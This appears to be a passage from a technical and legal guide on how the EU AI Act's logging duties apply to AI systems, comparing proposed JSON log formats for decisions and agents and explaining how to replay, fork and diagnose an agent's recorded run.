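The hospitals and the county in the earlier cases kept logs largely for their own reasons. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, will soon require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events as they run. For most of these systems, the Act sets out what the logs are for but doesn't list their fields or specify a file format. Several people have proposed JSON formats to fill that gap, and some of the proposals describe the law inaccurately.

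### What the Act requires

The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 12 is about what the system must be capable of. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The events it can record must be relevant to three purposes. The examples in the right-hand column below are illustrations, not part of the Act:

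| Purpose in Article 12(2) | A record that would help |
|---|---|
| Identify situations where the system may present a risk, or a substantial modification of it | A perception snapshot that omits a person the cameras filmed; the model version |
| Help the provider monitor the system after putting it on the market | Override logs from many customers |
| Help the deployer monitor the system in use | An override log that includes what the screen displayed |

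A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

The EU AI Act's logging duty is far less specific than the US rule for crash recorders, which specifies 15 compulsory fields and how often to sample them. Two companies could log quite different events and both argue that they had complied with the Act.

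Only one kind of system gets a list of contents. Article 12(3) applies to remote biometric identification, for example software that compares faces in a crowd with a police watch list. These systems must be able to record at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

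This minimum includes who checked a match but not whether they agreed with it, so it falls short of an override log. It also leaves out searches that found no match. If the software failed to recognise somebody on the watch list, the log wouldn't need to contain the image, so nobody could find the mistake from the log. This limit is reasonable because the alternative is to store the face of everyone who walks past.

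Article 19(1), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26(6), as reproduced by the law firm site activeMind.legal, gives deployers the same duty in nearly the same words. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

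Who has to keep a log therefore depends on where it is stored. A hospital will probably hold the log if it runs the software on its own computers, and the provider will if the software runs on the provider's servers. A contract should specify who keeps the log, because each side could otherwise assume that the other has it. These provisions don't establish who else may read the log, which was the difficulty for the plaintiffs in *Benavides*.

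The six-month minimum is short for some of the uses described above. Nanji and colleagues studied three years of alerts, and *Benavides* reached a jury six years after the crash. Some companies may have to keep logs for longer because the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", but it gives no figure above the minimum.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, postponed them. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery. The site gives the same dates for Articles 19 and 26. The invented shop's refund agent probably falls outside both annexes, in which case the shop would not have to comply with Article 12.

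A company can't easily tell from three broad purposes whether its logs are good enough, so the Act relies on harmonised standards for the detail. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The two standards projects that matter most for logging are the international ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, and the European prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight. The "pr" marks a draft, and a proposal from August 2026 still cites the standard under that number. Neither a draft nor an independently published format creates that presumption.

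### A single record for logs that are usually separate

The Decision Event Schema, which Solozobov published in April 2026, is the most detailed of the independent formats. He argues that different systems log different facts about one automated decision. In the shop, the software that runs the model might log the agent's version and its confidence in a refund. A policy engine, which checks requests against written rules, would log the rule that allowed the payment, and monitoring software would log how long the payment took. If the three logs share no identifier, nobody can reliably reconstruct the decision.

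Solozobov counts governance frameworks such as the AI Act as a fourth layer, although they differ from the other layers because they set requirements and don't generate logs. But his point that these requirements lack a data model is fair, at least for Article 12.

His schema has six groups of fields. He designed each to resist a particular way in which records become less useful over time:

| Field group | Main contents | Problem it is meant to resist |
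|---|---|---|
| `decision_context` | Inputs, their sources and versions, software settings | Logged inputs no longer match the ones the system used |
| `decision_logic` | Rules evaluated, model output, final output | The recorded path no longer matches the live software |
| `decision_boundary` | Other systems that supplied or used the decision | Coverage shrinks as more systems are connected |
| `decision_quality_indicators` | Confidence, calibration date, missing data, risk level | People stop maintaining quality measures under pressure |
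| `human_override_record` | Who intervened, original and final output, reason | Overrides become so routine that nobody reviews them |
| `temporal_metadata` | Time, sequence number, hashes, retention period | The outcome becomes known long after the decision |

A field can't prevent these problems by itself, as the irrelevant override reasons in Wright and colleagues' study showed. Solozobov accepts that his own fields would be subject to the same drift.

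Only ten fields are compulsory in every record. They include an identifier, the type of decision, the output, the time and whether a person overrode the system. An override makes further fields compulsory, including the original output, the new output and the time of the change. If the overridden decision came from software, the record must also contain the reason for the override and the role or identity of the person who made it.

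### Choosing how much to record

Recording everything takes time and storage, so Solozobov defines three tiers:

| Tier | Estimated size per record | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 200 to 500 bytes | Every decision |
| Sampled | 2 to 5 KB | Decisions that cross a threshold, such as high risk or low confidence |
| Full | 5 to 20 KB | High-stakes or unusual decisions |

"Sampled" is a misleading name, because the system picks these decisions by rule, not at random. The rule will miss errors that the system doesn't detect. If Allegheny County had chosen tiers by displayed risk, the families with wrongly low scores would have had the least detailed records. A company that uses tiers should also keep full records for a random sample of ordinary decisions.

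Many high-risk systems may not need tiers. A lender that made 100,000 automated decisions a day would produce about 18 million records in six months. At 5 to 20 KB each, full records would take up roughly 90 to 360 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. The lender would average just over one decision a second, and even the slowest method that Solozobov considers could handle an estimated 3 to 13 full records a second. Busy periods would need a queue or a faster method. Tiers make more sense for systems such as advertising exchanges or payment networks. Solozobov puts the limit for full records at around 100,000 a second with the fastest methods.

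He also advises providers to record every decision by a high-risk system at the sampled tier or above, partly because of the Act's separate rules on technical documentation. If they follow that advice, the lightweight tier is mainly for systems that Article 12 doesn't cover.

All these speeds are estimates. Solozobov took published speeds for other logging systems, most of which used smaller records, and divided them by 2 to 5 for lightweight records and by 10 to 50 for full ones. He hasn't measured an implementation of the schema, though he plans to. He notes that the reduction for hash chains partly counts the same overhead twice, so the real speed may be higher.

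### The same refund in two logs

Solozobov's main comparison is with Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine. A program sends it a question, such as whether an agent may issue a refund, and it evaluates the owner's rules and returns an answer. A simplified entry in its decision log for the lamp refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "decision_id": "d-5521",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T10:02:12Z",
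  "path": "shop/refunds/allow",
  "input": {"agent": "refund-agent", "order": "1182", "amount_usd": 46},
  "result": true
}
```

The `path` identifies the rule, and `result` shows that the rule allowed the refund. Suppose the manager then reduced the amount to $40. A record in Solozobov's format could hold the whole story, with values again invented and hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.3.0",
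  "decision_context": {
    "decision_id": "d-5521",
    "decision_type": "shop:refund"
  },
  "decision_logic": {
    "logic_type": "hybrid",
    "model_inference": {
      "model_id": "refund-agent-3",
      "prediction": {"amount_usd": 46},
      "confidence": 0.92
    },
    "policy_evaluation": {
      "policy_id": "refunds",
      "policy_version": "4",
      "evaluation_result": "allow"
    },
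    "combination_method": "cascading",
    "output": {"amount_usd": 40}
  },
  "decision_quality_indicators": {"decision_risk_level": "low"},
  "human_override_record": {
    "override_occurred": true,
    "override_actor": {"actor_id": "staff-7", "actor_role": "supervisor"},
    "original_output": {"amount_usd": 46},
    "overridden_output": {"amount_usd": 40},
    "override_rationale": "Delivery charge was not part of the request",
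    "override_timestamp": "2026-10-05T10:05:40Z"
  },
  "temporal_metadata": {
    "event_timestamp": "2026-10-05T10:05:40Z",
    "sequence_number": 5521,
    "hash_chain": {
      "previous_hash": "9b1c...",
      "current_hash": "47de...",
      "algorithm": "SHA-256"
    },
    "evidence_tier": "sampled"
  }
}
```

Someone who read only the policy log would conclude that the shop had approved a $46 refund. The log accurately records that the engine approved that amount, but it has no place for the manager's correction. The longer record shows both amounts and the reason for the change. In this respect it is better than CHAP's main sample, which keeps only a hash of the original draft.

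The longer record puts the final output and the override in the same entry, which nobody may edit after the system has sealed it with a hash. The shop's software must therefore hold the entry open for the three and a half minutes until the manager acts, and could lose it in a crash. The software could instead write one record at 10:02 and add a linked record for the override. This is safer, but a reader has to join two records again.

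Solozobov compares the formats on 11 capabilities. His own format has all 11 and Open Policy Agent's log has three, but he devised some of the capabilities himself, such as evidence tiers and the mapping to types of decay. Open Policy Agent's `input` field can also hold any JSON that the calling program sends. A shop could put the model version and confidence there, or use the `decision_id` to join the policy log to a separate override log. Existing logs can often hold the same information as a new format, but standard fields make it more likely that different companies will record the same things.

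The schema also covers less than its name suggests. Solozobov excludes continuous control systems, agents that keep learning as they act, and generative AI that produces open-ended output. These exclusions rule out a robot's steering and probably much of what an AI agent writes, but a single yes-or-no decision about a refund still fits.

### Two formats for AI agents and runtimes

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format specifically for agents. Like Sato's intent declaration, it is an individual Internet-Draft, and its current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Each JSON object describes one event, such as a tool call, a decision, an error or a request for human help. The main export format is JSONL.

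Every record has twelve compulsory fields. They cover the record's identifier and time, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action and its details, the outcome, how thoroughly other parties have verified the agent's identity, two links to the previous record, and a `record_phase`. The `record_phase` field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif added it because the format's first version let a company log a refusal after the fact and present it as proof that a check had stopped the action.

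The meaning of the outcome depends on the record's phase. In a record written before an action, `success` means that the agent had permission to proceed, while in one written afterwards it means that the action worked. A program that counted every `success` as a completed payment would count some payments twice and include others that never happened.

Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in these records and requires hashes instead. In the lamp refund, the payment entry would name the tool and contain a hash of the order number and amount, but nobody could read $46 from it, so the shop would have to keep the original data in another system. Hashing doesn't necessarily keep such data private. There are only 10,000 possible amounts up to $100, so somebody who knew the order number and the format could try them all until one produced the same hash.

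In *AIREP*, Abak (2026) proposes the AI Runtime Evidence Protocol, which records whether a system decided to release an output, block it, defer it, redact part of it, pass it to a person or shut down. In version 0.1, each record has nine required parts: the version number, the subject, the input, a claim, the output, the evidence, the directive, the scope and the integrity data. Like Sharif's records, Abak's mostly contain references and hashes instead of content.

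The `scope` part is unusual and could be useful in other formats. It has two lists, one of what the evidence covers and another of what it doesn't. In Abak's example, the evidence covers the fact that safety and ethics checks ran, but not whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Leaving the second list empty amounts to claiming that the evidence covers everything material. A careless producer could copy the same limitations into every record, but a reader would at least have something specific to challenge.

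Version 0.2, released as a beta in September 2026, splits the evidence into four types of record. For the refund, a Decision record would show that the system authorised $40. A Control record could show that the payment service received the instruction, and an Execution record could show that the service reported carrying it out. An Effect record would hold somebody's observation of the result, such as $40 arriving on the customer's card. An ordinary log might record only "refund issued", which leaves unclear whether the customer got the money.

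The three formats compare as follows:

| | Decision Event Schema (Solozobov) | Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | AIREP (Abak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record describes | A decision | An event in an agent's session | A decision about an output; four record types in version 0.2 |
| Compulsory in every record | Ten fields | Twelve fields | Nine parts in version 0.1 |
| Inputs | Optional at the lightweight tier; values or hashes | Hashes only, and optional | A reference |
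| Human override | Compulsory yes or no, with details if yes | Optional | No dedicated part in version 0.1 |
| Status | One author's published schema, speeds not measured | Individual Internet-Draft | Experimental beta |

AIREP appears to have had more outside testing than the other two. One independent developer wrote software that produced version 0.1 records. Another wrote a program to check version 0.2 records, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. Abak attributes the remaining case to a mistake in the expected result. He adds that the tests used different versions, so nobody has yet shown that two outside parties can exchange AIREP records. The tests also didn't examine whether the records help in investigating a failure.

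### Where the proposals misstate Article 12

Abak describes Article 12 accurately and doesn't claim that his format makes a system compliant. The other two proposals attribute requirements to the Act that its text doesn't contain, or place them in the wrong article:

| Claim | Text of the Act |
|---|---|
| Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards (Sharif) | Article 12(2) lists purposes and doesn't mention standards |
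| Article 12(1) sets the six-month minimum (Sharif) | Articles 19(1) and 26(6) set it |
| Article 12(1) covers the recording of each period of use (Sharif) | Article 12(3) does, and only for remote biometric identification |
| Article 12 requires tamper-resistant recording (Solozobov) | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) don't mention tampering |

Some of Sharif's wording probably comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did require logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. Lawmakers also renumbered the article during negotiations. Algolia's *Article 12*, a copy of an earlier text, has the biometric list in paragraph 4. Sharif puts it in paragraph 1, which matches neither that copy nor the final Act. His draft also gives August 2026 as the logging duty's start date, although the Omnibus had already moved it.

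Most of these errors would lead a company to log more than the Act requires, which does little harm beyond the cost, but one could lead it to log too little. Sharif matches the "reference database" to the identifiers of the agent and its model in his compliance checklist. For a face-recognition system, the reference database is the set of faces the software searched, such as a watch list. A police force that recorded only the model version couldn't show whether a wrongly stopped person had been on the list that day.

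The same checklist offers a hash of the input where Article 12(3) requires the input data that led to a match. A hash alone is not enough, because an investigator can't look at it and see that the camera caught a different person. The force could store the image separately and link it to the record, as Sharif allows.

Sharif also wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970, the project on logging, as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

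Solozobov's point about tampering has merit, but Article 12 does not require a hash chain. A log that its owner can rewrite without detection is poor evidence, and a regulator might reasonably give it less weight. A future standard could also require protection against changes.

### What to keep beyond the minimum

People who advise companies on the Act tend to ask for more than event logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an organisation chart doesn't prove that anyone oversees a system. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer is, what they have authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, where they escalate problems, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It also warns that medium-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't show that those policies cover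 a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

A hospital could easily test for that last problem by picking one decision from five months earlier each quarter and asking somebody to produce its complete record. If that takes a week and three phone calls to the supplier, the hospital finds out about the problem before it needs the record for an investigation.

*Record Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, recommends logging inputs, outputs, times, expected outputs and users' changes, and deciding in advance who may see the logs. None of the three formats requires expected outputs, although a provider needs them to judge whether overrides were right.

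Google recommends logging an agent's inputs, each tool call with its parameters, the outputs and, where feasible, intermediate reasoning. It also warns that such logs can contain sensitive data and need their own protection. OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of what an agent did on their behalf. Both suggestions are hard to reconcile with a log that contains only hashes, unless the company also keeps the readable material.

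The Allegheny study needed both the displayed scores and the families' correct histories, so it is a good test of what the compulsory fields would preserve. The compulsory `output` in Solozobov's schema could hold the displayed score, but a lightweight record wouldn't contain the false zeros that produced it. Sharif's compulsory fields needn't contain the score, and his optional field for outputs would hold only its hash. AIREP would hold a reference to the score. With any of these formats, the county could have repeated the study only if it had also kept the underlying data.

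A sensible record for a high-risk system would contain, or point to, the inputs in readable form, the software and rule versions, the output as the user saw it, any change the user made and why, and the eventual result, if known. Some of this is personal data, which the company must protect and may have to erase.

### Whether to settle on one format now

The reasons for agreeing on a format soon are partly practical. The logging duty for Annex III systems starts in December 2027, and a provider can't easily recover past inputs that its software didn't record. If each supplier designs its own log in the meantime, a hospital with ten suppliers will have ten formats, and a regulator will have many more. Those formats could be as hard to compare as the ten lists of override reasons in Wright and colleagues' study.

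The argument for waiting is that the designers are still discovering what a record needs. Sharif made a new field compulsory in his second version after people who had built software from the first found that it couldn't prove a check had happened in advance. Abak went from one type of record to four within months, and old AIREP records can't simply be converted into new ones. The independent developer who tried version 0.1 found that its signature rules could plausibly be read in more than one way. If a regulator had made either first version compulsory, companies would now be keeping records that the format's designer considers inadequate.

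The postponement to 2027 and 2028 makes waiting less risky, but it doesn't help a company buying a system now that it expects to use for ten years.

A small common core of fields would avoid most of the risk on both sides. The three formats already share much of this core. In all of them, each record identifies the decision or event, gives a time and a result, and links to the previous record. A standard could add the software version, a marker for whether the system wrote the record before or after acting, and any human change along with the original output. Each industry could then define its own inputs, since hospital records need doses and kidney function and robot records need distances. Suppliers should also have to publish their schemas and export their logs in a readable form, so that a hospital can still use its old logs after changing supplier.

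That core would not make every log comparable, and the industry-specific fields would take longer to agree on. But the core depends very little on how future systems work, because an investigator will still want to know which version of a system made a decision, when, and whether a person changed the result.

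## Replaying and diagnosing an agent's run from its log

Suppose the shop has kept a full log of the $46 refund and asks an engineer to find out what went wrong. "Replaying" the run could mean at least three things. She could read the recorded run in order, rerun the agent's program using the model and tool responses from the log, or send the original request to the live model again and see what it does.

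| Operation | What runs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the recorded run | Nothing | What the log contains, and in what order | Whether the log is complete |
| Re-execute with recorded responses | The agent's program, but not the model | Whether the program takes the same steps when it gets the same responses | Whether the model would give those responses again |
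| Ask the live model again | The program, the model and perhaps the tools | How often the agent behaves this way now | Why the model answered as it did the first time |

If the mistake is in the code that turns the agent's answer into a payment, rerunning the program with the recorded responses should reproduce it every time, and the engineer can test a repair without paying for model calls. If the model misread the manager's instruction, the rerun only repeats that misreading. To learn how often that happens, she would have to ask the live model many times, and the provider may have changed the model since the refund.

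The name of a replay mode doesn't always make clear what the mode does. NovaFabric, open-source software that records agents' runs, has a "semantic" replay mode. In the September report *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), this mode asks a live model again and compares the meaning of the answers. In his October report on a later version, also titled *NovaFabric*, the semantic mode runs nothing and scores the recorded responses by how similar their text is. A report on a replay should therefore state which parts ran live.

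### Storing responses so that a program can run again

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system for running agents that treats an append-only log as the authoritative record. The agent's working data is a graph of objects and their links, which ActiveGraph rebuilds from the log. Each event in the log has an identifier, a type, contents, a time and the name of its producer, and can also point to the event that caused it.

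A call to a language model goes through these steps:

1. The software puts the whole request into a standard form. This includes the instructions, the user's messages, the model's name, the tools on offer and the required output format.
2. It computes a hash of the request, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes.
3. It logs the request with its hash, sends it to the model, and logs the response under the same hash.
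4. During a replay, the program builds the request again and the software recomputes the hash. If the log has a response under that hash, the software returns it and doesn't call the model.

Tool calls work in the same way, with a key based on the tool's name and its inputs. A much simplified version in Python looks like this:

```python
def ask_model(request, stored, replaying):
    text = json.dumps(request, sort_keys=True)
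    key = hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
    if replaying:
        return stored[key]
    stored[key] = call_live_model(request)
    return stored[key]
```

Sorting the field names gives two requests the same hash if they differ only in field order. Changing one word in a request changes its hash, so the program can't receive the response to a different request.

This short version fails when the agent makes the same request twice and gets different responses. Suppose it checks the status of order 1182 twice and gets "awaiting return" and then "returned". Both requests have the same hash, so a store that keeps only one response per hash would overwrite the first response with the second. On replay, the first check would wrongly show that the customer had already returned the lamp. A real system also needs to record each response's place in the sequence.

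In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researches three sample companies as possible investments. The run produces 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and repeating it gives an identical log. The demonstration comes with prerecorded responses, so even the first run doesn't need a live model. The identical logs therefore show that the rest of the program is repeatable, which is all Nakajima claims for replay.

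Recorded responses also keep a replay from repeating an action in the outside world. When the engineer replays the refund, the program reads the payment service's stored confirmation instead of paying the customer again.

### Strict and permissive replay

A replay will match the original run only if the program depends on nothing outside the log. ActiveGraph's rules therefore forbid code from reading the clock or generating random numbers directly. The software doesn't check for violations in advance, but one of its two replay modes can expose them.

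Permissive replay, the default when a user loads an old run, takes the events from the log and uses stored responses wherever the hashes match. If somebody has edited a prompt, the hash no longer matches, so the software makes a fresh call and logs the result as a new event. Strict replay reruns the agent's code, compares each event with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference.

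Nakajima gives the example of code that reads the computer's clock, which passes permissive replay but fails strict replay. In the shop, the code might allow refunds for 30 days after delivery and get today's date from the clock. On 5 October the order is 20 days old, so the code logs "eligible". If the engineer runs a strict replay in December, the same code logs "too late", and the replay stops at that event. She can fix this by making the code use the time recorded in the original event.

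Nakajima calls a successful strict replay a proof that the run is reproducible, which is a little too strong. If the engineer had replayed the refund on 6 October, when the order was 21 days old, the code would still have logged "eligible" and the replay would have succeeded despite the fault. She could catch more faults of this kind by setting the computer's clock to a different month before the replay.

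### When the log has no matching response

ActiveGraph's permissive mode makes a live call when it can't find a stored response. According to the October report, NovaFabric's "mocked" re-execution mode instead ends the replay with an error by default if the program makes a model call that has no recorded response, makes a tool call that doesn't match the record, or leaves a recorded response unused. An optional permissive setting logs each mismatch and continues, and may send some unsupported types of model call to the real provider.

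ActiveGraph's behaviour suits a developer who has changed a prompt and wants to see the effect. NovaFabric's refusal is better for an investigator, because a replay that mixes old and new responses no longer reproduces the original run, and she might not notice a new response if it looked plausible.

Stored model responses are not enough to replay most agents. In September, Seyedkazemi Ardebili reported replaying ten recorded runs with NovaFabric and finding no sign of a live model call in any of them. Only two finished within the 300-second limit. The other eight got stuck trying to reach outside systems, because NovaFabric supplied the model's responses but not the tools'. The replay record also wrongly counted the tool calls as served from the log, when the program had made them live. He has since corrected that field.

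The October version can supply results for some tools, including those that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Seyedkazemi Ardebili hasn't repeated the test, so it isn't known how many of the ten runs would now finish. NovaFabric also can't supply a tool's result if the recorder kept only a hash of it. The same problem would affect a run recorded only in Sharif's hash-based format.

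A recorder can also lose data without reporting an error. In an earlier version of NovaFabric, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the gap by listing the types of record each run should produce and comparing them with what the software had saved. He would have missed it if he had only checked that recording finished successfully. After the repairs, recordings contained about 65% of the expected types on average. Most of the remaining gap comes from events that NovaFabric cannot record.

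### Forking a run to test a change

A fork is a new run that shares its beginning with an old one. ActiveGraph copies the old events up to a chosen point, rebuilds the agent's state from them, and continues with a separate log. If an engineer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps reuse stored responses and she pays only for the rest. The software then lists the objects and links that differ between the two runs. Starting from a saved state can make a very long run faster to rebuild.

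The engineer could use forks for the experiment described earlier, in which she reruns the agent several times with and without the words "but not the delivery charge". If she forks the run just after the agent looked up the order, every rerun starts from the same data. She should run the forks in a test copy of the shop's systems so that they don't pay the customer again.

This works only if each fork restores everything that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, saved the environment's state at 24 points, restored five copies of each state and compared how the copies and the original continued.

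In the main version of the test, the five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of them when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all five copies restarted from the same wrong position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, the copies matched the original at all 24 points.

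An engineer who compared the copies only with one another would have thought the restoration had worked. Comparing final grades would not have helped either, because they were all identical. She needs to compare an unedited fork with the original run, step by step, before she trusts a fork that contains a change.

### Why a live model may answer differently at temperature zero

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same request should in theory get the same answer every time.

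In practice the scores can vary slightly because computers round numbers. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The result therefore depends on the order of the operations, and a model adds millions of numbers for every token.

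A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a change in batch size can make the hardware add numbers in a different order. If two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding difference can change which one scores higher and is added to the text. Everything after that token may then be different.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, and got 80 different outputs, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then began to differ. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that the main cause of the variation is the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size.

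A server can avoid this by always adding numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. An OpenAI forum post with the same title, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that the researchers' modified software produced only one distinct output but took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, in another server program.

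*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes a cause other than batching. A server that reuses stored calculations from earlier requests can give different answers even if it handles requests one at a time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also identifies the number and type of graphics processors as causes. A company that runs its own model can hold most of these conditions constant and record them. A customer of a hosted model usually can't, so a single new answer is weak evidence about an old one.

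### Financial agents with unreliable records

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two sets of invented financial tasks. In one, the agent decided whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate an alert about a transaction. In the other, it decided whether to fix, escalate or quarantine a faulty data record. Each case went to the same agent three or eight times so the records would show how consistently the agent behaved.

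The final decisions were often more consistent than the steps leading to them. On the data-record task, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same recorded decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. Some variation also appeared at temperature zero. GPT-OSS 20B, run locally with a fixed random seed, gave the same recorded decision in all eight runs for 86% of the transaction alerts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for every alert.

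The log of these decisions has a serious defect because it doesn't show which labels came from the model and which came from the parser, the code that extracts the decision from the model's text. The parser sometimes couldn't find an allowed label, so it filled in the last one on the list, which was "investigate" for alerts and "quarantine" for data records. An agent that wrote unreadable answers every time would therefore appear perfectly consistent.

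In case DQ-001, one of Khatchadourian's examples, a data record contained a negative trade price, and all three runs ended with "quarantine". That is a sensible choice, but it is also the parser's default, so nobody can tell from the log whether the model made it in any of the runs.

The second defect was that when the decisions for a case changed between runs, the software rewrote the logs and replaced the tool outputs with empty lists. An investigator would most want to see the outputs in those cases, because a tool that returned different data might explain the change. An investigator also couldn't tell from an empty list whether the outputs had been removed or the tool had found nothing.

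The logs for the Claude models contained a third error. They listed the temperature as zero, but the software had never sent that setting to the provider, so the models ran at the provider's default. Khatchadourian reports all three errors himself and limits his conclusions accordingly.

A better record of one run might look like this, with invented field names and values:

```json
{
  "case_id": "DQ-001",
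  "attempt": 2,
  "settings_intended": {"temperature": 0},
  "settings_sent": {},
  "tool_calls": [
    {
      "name": "get_historical_fixes",
      "arguments": {"pattern": "negative_price"},
      "result_status": "returned",
      "result": []
    }
  ],
  "raw_answer": "Hold this record until someone checks the price.",
  "decision_source": "parser_default",
  "decision": "quarantine"
}
```

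The `decision_source` field would have distinguished the parser's defaults from the model's choices, and `raw_answer` would have let a person check what the model wrote. The parser missed a clear answer because the answer didn't contain the word "quarantine". The two `settings` fields would have shown that the temperature was missing.

For the tools, `result` holds the returned data and `result_status` shows whether the tool returned anything. In this record, the tool worked and found no earlier fixes. A status of `not_recorded` would mean the log had lost the result. These fields would not have stopped the software from rewriting its logs. It should have written its summary to a new file and left the original records unchanged.

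### Checking a record against a second one

Khatchadourian corrected the parser problem in newer experiments. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, describes 600 runs from July 2026 in which the software marked an unreadable answer as invalid and did not fill in a label. He excluded every case with an invalid record, which left 570 runs. The table shows how often a run matched the most common result for its case:

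| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Each case had three runs, so a figure could not fall below 33% even if all three differed. Some of the variation in the last row is harmless, such as a differently worded note to a colleague.

A log that keeps only tool names can miss differences between runs that could matter a great deal. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and decided to escalate each time. In the first run, it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing. In the other two, it found an entry covering 50 similar cases that had been escalated.

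Khatchadourian also tested whether records can be consistent with one another and still be missing data. He took the records of 48 runs in which the agents had behaved the same way every time and made two altered copies of each, one without the first tool call and one without any tool calls. The altered records still agreed perfectly. A schema check accepted them all, since an empty list is a valid list. A check for required tools caught the deletions in only half the runs, because the tools were optional in the rest.

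Comparing each record with a second one caught every deletion. The second record was a list of completed calls kept by the component that runs the tools, and Khatchadourian left it unchanged. Both records came from the same program, so a fault that affected both would have gone unnoticed. The shop could get a more independent check by comparing its agent's log with the payment provider's.

### Finding the step that went wrong

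An agent's log may contain dozens of steps, and an early mistake can cause trouble much later. Researchers have tested whether language models can find the decisive mistake in the log of a failed run. The usual score is step accuracy, the share of runs in which the model names the right step.

The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 identified the step that caused the failure in only 31% of the automatically generated runs and GPT-4.1 in 30%, even though both could see the correct answer to the task. In TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, models also have to find errors in agents' logs. The 118 information-search logs in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) probably come from TRAIL.

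Simple methods still do badly on Who&When. *DeFA* (2026) tested three models that read the log one step at a time. They identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs and came within three steps in about 60%, which could save an engineer some time in a long log. But in a ten-step log, three steps either side can cover most of the run.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) argues that repetitive and irrelevant text in logs distracts language models. It reports that a smaller, specialised program finds the faulty step more accurately than methods based on language models, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them.

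Human annotators supplied the correct answers for Who&When, so these scores measure how often a model agrees with the annotators, not how well another person would do with the same log.

*ReCast* (2026) describes a newer collection, Who&When Pro, for which researchers took successful runs, introduced one mistake into each, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. They therefore know which step caused each failure without relying on annotators' judgement. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already find nearly all of the mistakes in them.

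That near-perfect performance may partly reflect clues the researchers left by accident. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one of the systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the step with the planted mistake. A model could find that step by looking for the gap, without understanding the error. *BLADE* (2026) describes removing background data that revealed where the mistakes were. Real failures lack such clues, so a tool may do worse on them than on planted mistakes.

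Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that an engineer reading a finished log can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely happened in the same run. The refund agent might have misread a price at step 3 but overpaid only because it ignored the delivery charge at step 5. To find out, the engineer would have to correct step 3 in a fork and see whether the overpayment disappeared.

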